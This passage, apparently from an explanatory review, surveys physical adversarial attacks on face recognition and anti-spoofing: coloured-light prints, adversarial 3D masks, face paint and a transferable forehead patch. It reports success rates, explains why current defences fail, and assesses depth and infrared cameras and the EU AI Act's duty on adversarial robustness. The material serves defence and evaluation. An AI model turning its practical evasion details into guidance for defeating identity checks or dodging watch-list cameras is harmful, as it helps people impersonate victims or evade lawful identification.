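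Cao and colleagues attacked a research pipeline with three stages: an anti-spoofing model, an image-quality check and face matching. Under ordinary light, 7% of the prints passed the anti-spoofing model. Under the best coloured light, 96% did, and they report an overall success rate of 88% against the pipeline. They define that rate as the share matched to the victim among images that had already passed the earlier checks, so the share that passed all three stages would be at most 0.96 × 0.88, or about 84%.

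Two commercial anti-spoofing products did far better. Of 500 photographs taken under light of randomly chosen colours, 10.6% fooled one and 3.2% fooled the other. Part of the reason is that the products require the area around the face to be in the picture, where the edges of the paper show, and that one of them often rejected pictures taken in odd light. Limits on access prevented the researchers from searching for the best colour against these products, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

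AdvColor is hard for both kinds of defence to stop. There is no patch to remove, and a better recogniser doesn't help because the print shows the victim's face, which even a perfect recogniser would match, so the defence has to protect the anti-spoofing model. Cao and colleagues tried ten existing defences. On a mix of ordinary and coloured images, the eight that filter the input or strengthen the model separated live faces from fakes with scores of 0.50 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. The better of the two that try to detect attacked images scored 0.71. Adversarial training on colours raised the score on the mix to 0.79 but lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and a new simulated attack still fooled the trained model 85% of the time.

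Textured 3D masks are also hard to defend against. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes *AT3D*, an attack that changes the shape and texture of a computer model of a face, which the attacker prints in 3D and wears. It can fool both recognition and anti-spoofing. Removing the mask from the image with a purifier would leave no face to recognise, and training on small rectangles doesn't prepare a model for a different face. The comparison threshold can still help. Ibsen and colleagues cite tests of ordinary silicone masks, without adversarial texture, in which two commercial systems accepted at most 28.2% at a FAR of 0.1% and rejected the masks at 0.01%. An adversarial mask is designed to raise the similarity score, so it may be accepted even at the stricter threshold.

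Face paint is cheaper than a mask but is useful only for dodging. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026), Borsukiewicz and colleagues searched for simple stripes and chevrons that lower the similarity between two pictures of the same person. They painted three patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs in steady light, including some without paint. The table shows how accurately some of the ten recognisers they tested matched pictures of the same person.

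| Recogniser | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| ResNet with 50 layers | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| ResNet with 100 layers | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| EdgeFace, a transformer | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

When the researchers used an image generator to add the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26.2%, so simulation greatly overstated this attack. Paint is mainly a problem for data-side defences, because a filter that blanked out every painted area could remove most of the face, and one that looks for a compact patch may find none. On the model side, choosing a stronger recogniser helped a great deal here, without any adversarial training. But the painters designed no pattern against a defended model, and the photographs were easy to match. Real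 watch-list searches compare each face with many more people in worse light, so a drop in similarity that was harmless in this test could hide someone.

A patch can also be hard to defend against if it works on models that were not used to design it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (September 2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues describe such a patch, a smooth grey pattern worn on the forehead to avoid recognition. They designed it using only the similarity scores of an ArcFace model, then filmed ten people walking towards a camera. When matching the footage against a gallery of LFW faces, ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% of indoor frames and 66% of outdoor frames. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, did so in 92% and 96%.

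The patch transferred more convincingly to ArcFace than to FaceNet. In the digital tests, it defeated FaceNet 86.4% of the time, but a forehead copied from another person did so 68.2% of the time and a plain grey rectangle in the same place 15.9%, so FaceNet evidently relies heavily on the forehead. Against ArcFace, the patch succeeded 80.7% of the time, the copied forehead 5.7% and the grey rectangle 2.3%.

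This patch weakens model-side defences that depend on secrecy or on limiting the number of queries. Commercial services slow down anyone who submits thousands of images, but the attacker can run those queries on a model of her own. Because it is smooth, the patch may also get past filters that look for sharp changes of brightness, though Kaznacheev and colleagues didn't test it against any defence. RADAP, which outlines the area and blanks it out, seems better suited, since the patch leaves the eyes, nose and mouth in view.

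### What depth and infrared cameras add

Adding a different kind of camera leaves the image processing and the recogniser's weights unchanged, so it is neither a data-side nor a model-side defence. The attacker then needs one object that works against both cameras.

The anti-spoofing model that AdvColor fooled had learned from estimated depth, but it had to infer depth from an ordinary colour picture, and coloured light distorted the result. A depth camera measures shape directly. A flat print stays flat under light of any colour, so AdvColor should fail against one. Depth adds much less against glasses, a forehead patch or paint, because the wearer has a real face of the right shape, or against a 3D mask, which is designed to have a convincing shape. Ibsen and colleagues point out that even a printed T-shirt can appear three-dimensional if the wearer puts a hand or an object underneath.

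Infrared cameras should help with some of the attacks that depth sensing misses. Inks that differ strongly in visible light can look alike in near infrared, which would hide a printed pattern, and a mask may reflect infrared differently from skin. Both effects depend on the materials, and an attacker who knows about the camera can choose materials to avoid them.

Apple's Face ID uses depth and infrared, and the evidence on how well it resists attack is mixed. Several of the painted volunteers in *Adversarial Camouflage* couldn't unlock their phones, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute to a strict threshold. Staying locked is the safe way for a phone to fail, but a watch-list camera with the same sensors would have missed these people. Cao and colleagues cite researchers who got past Face ID with modified glasses.

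### The legal duty

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include remote biometric identification but not checks that only confirm a claimed identity.
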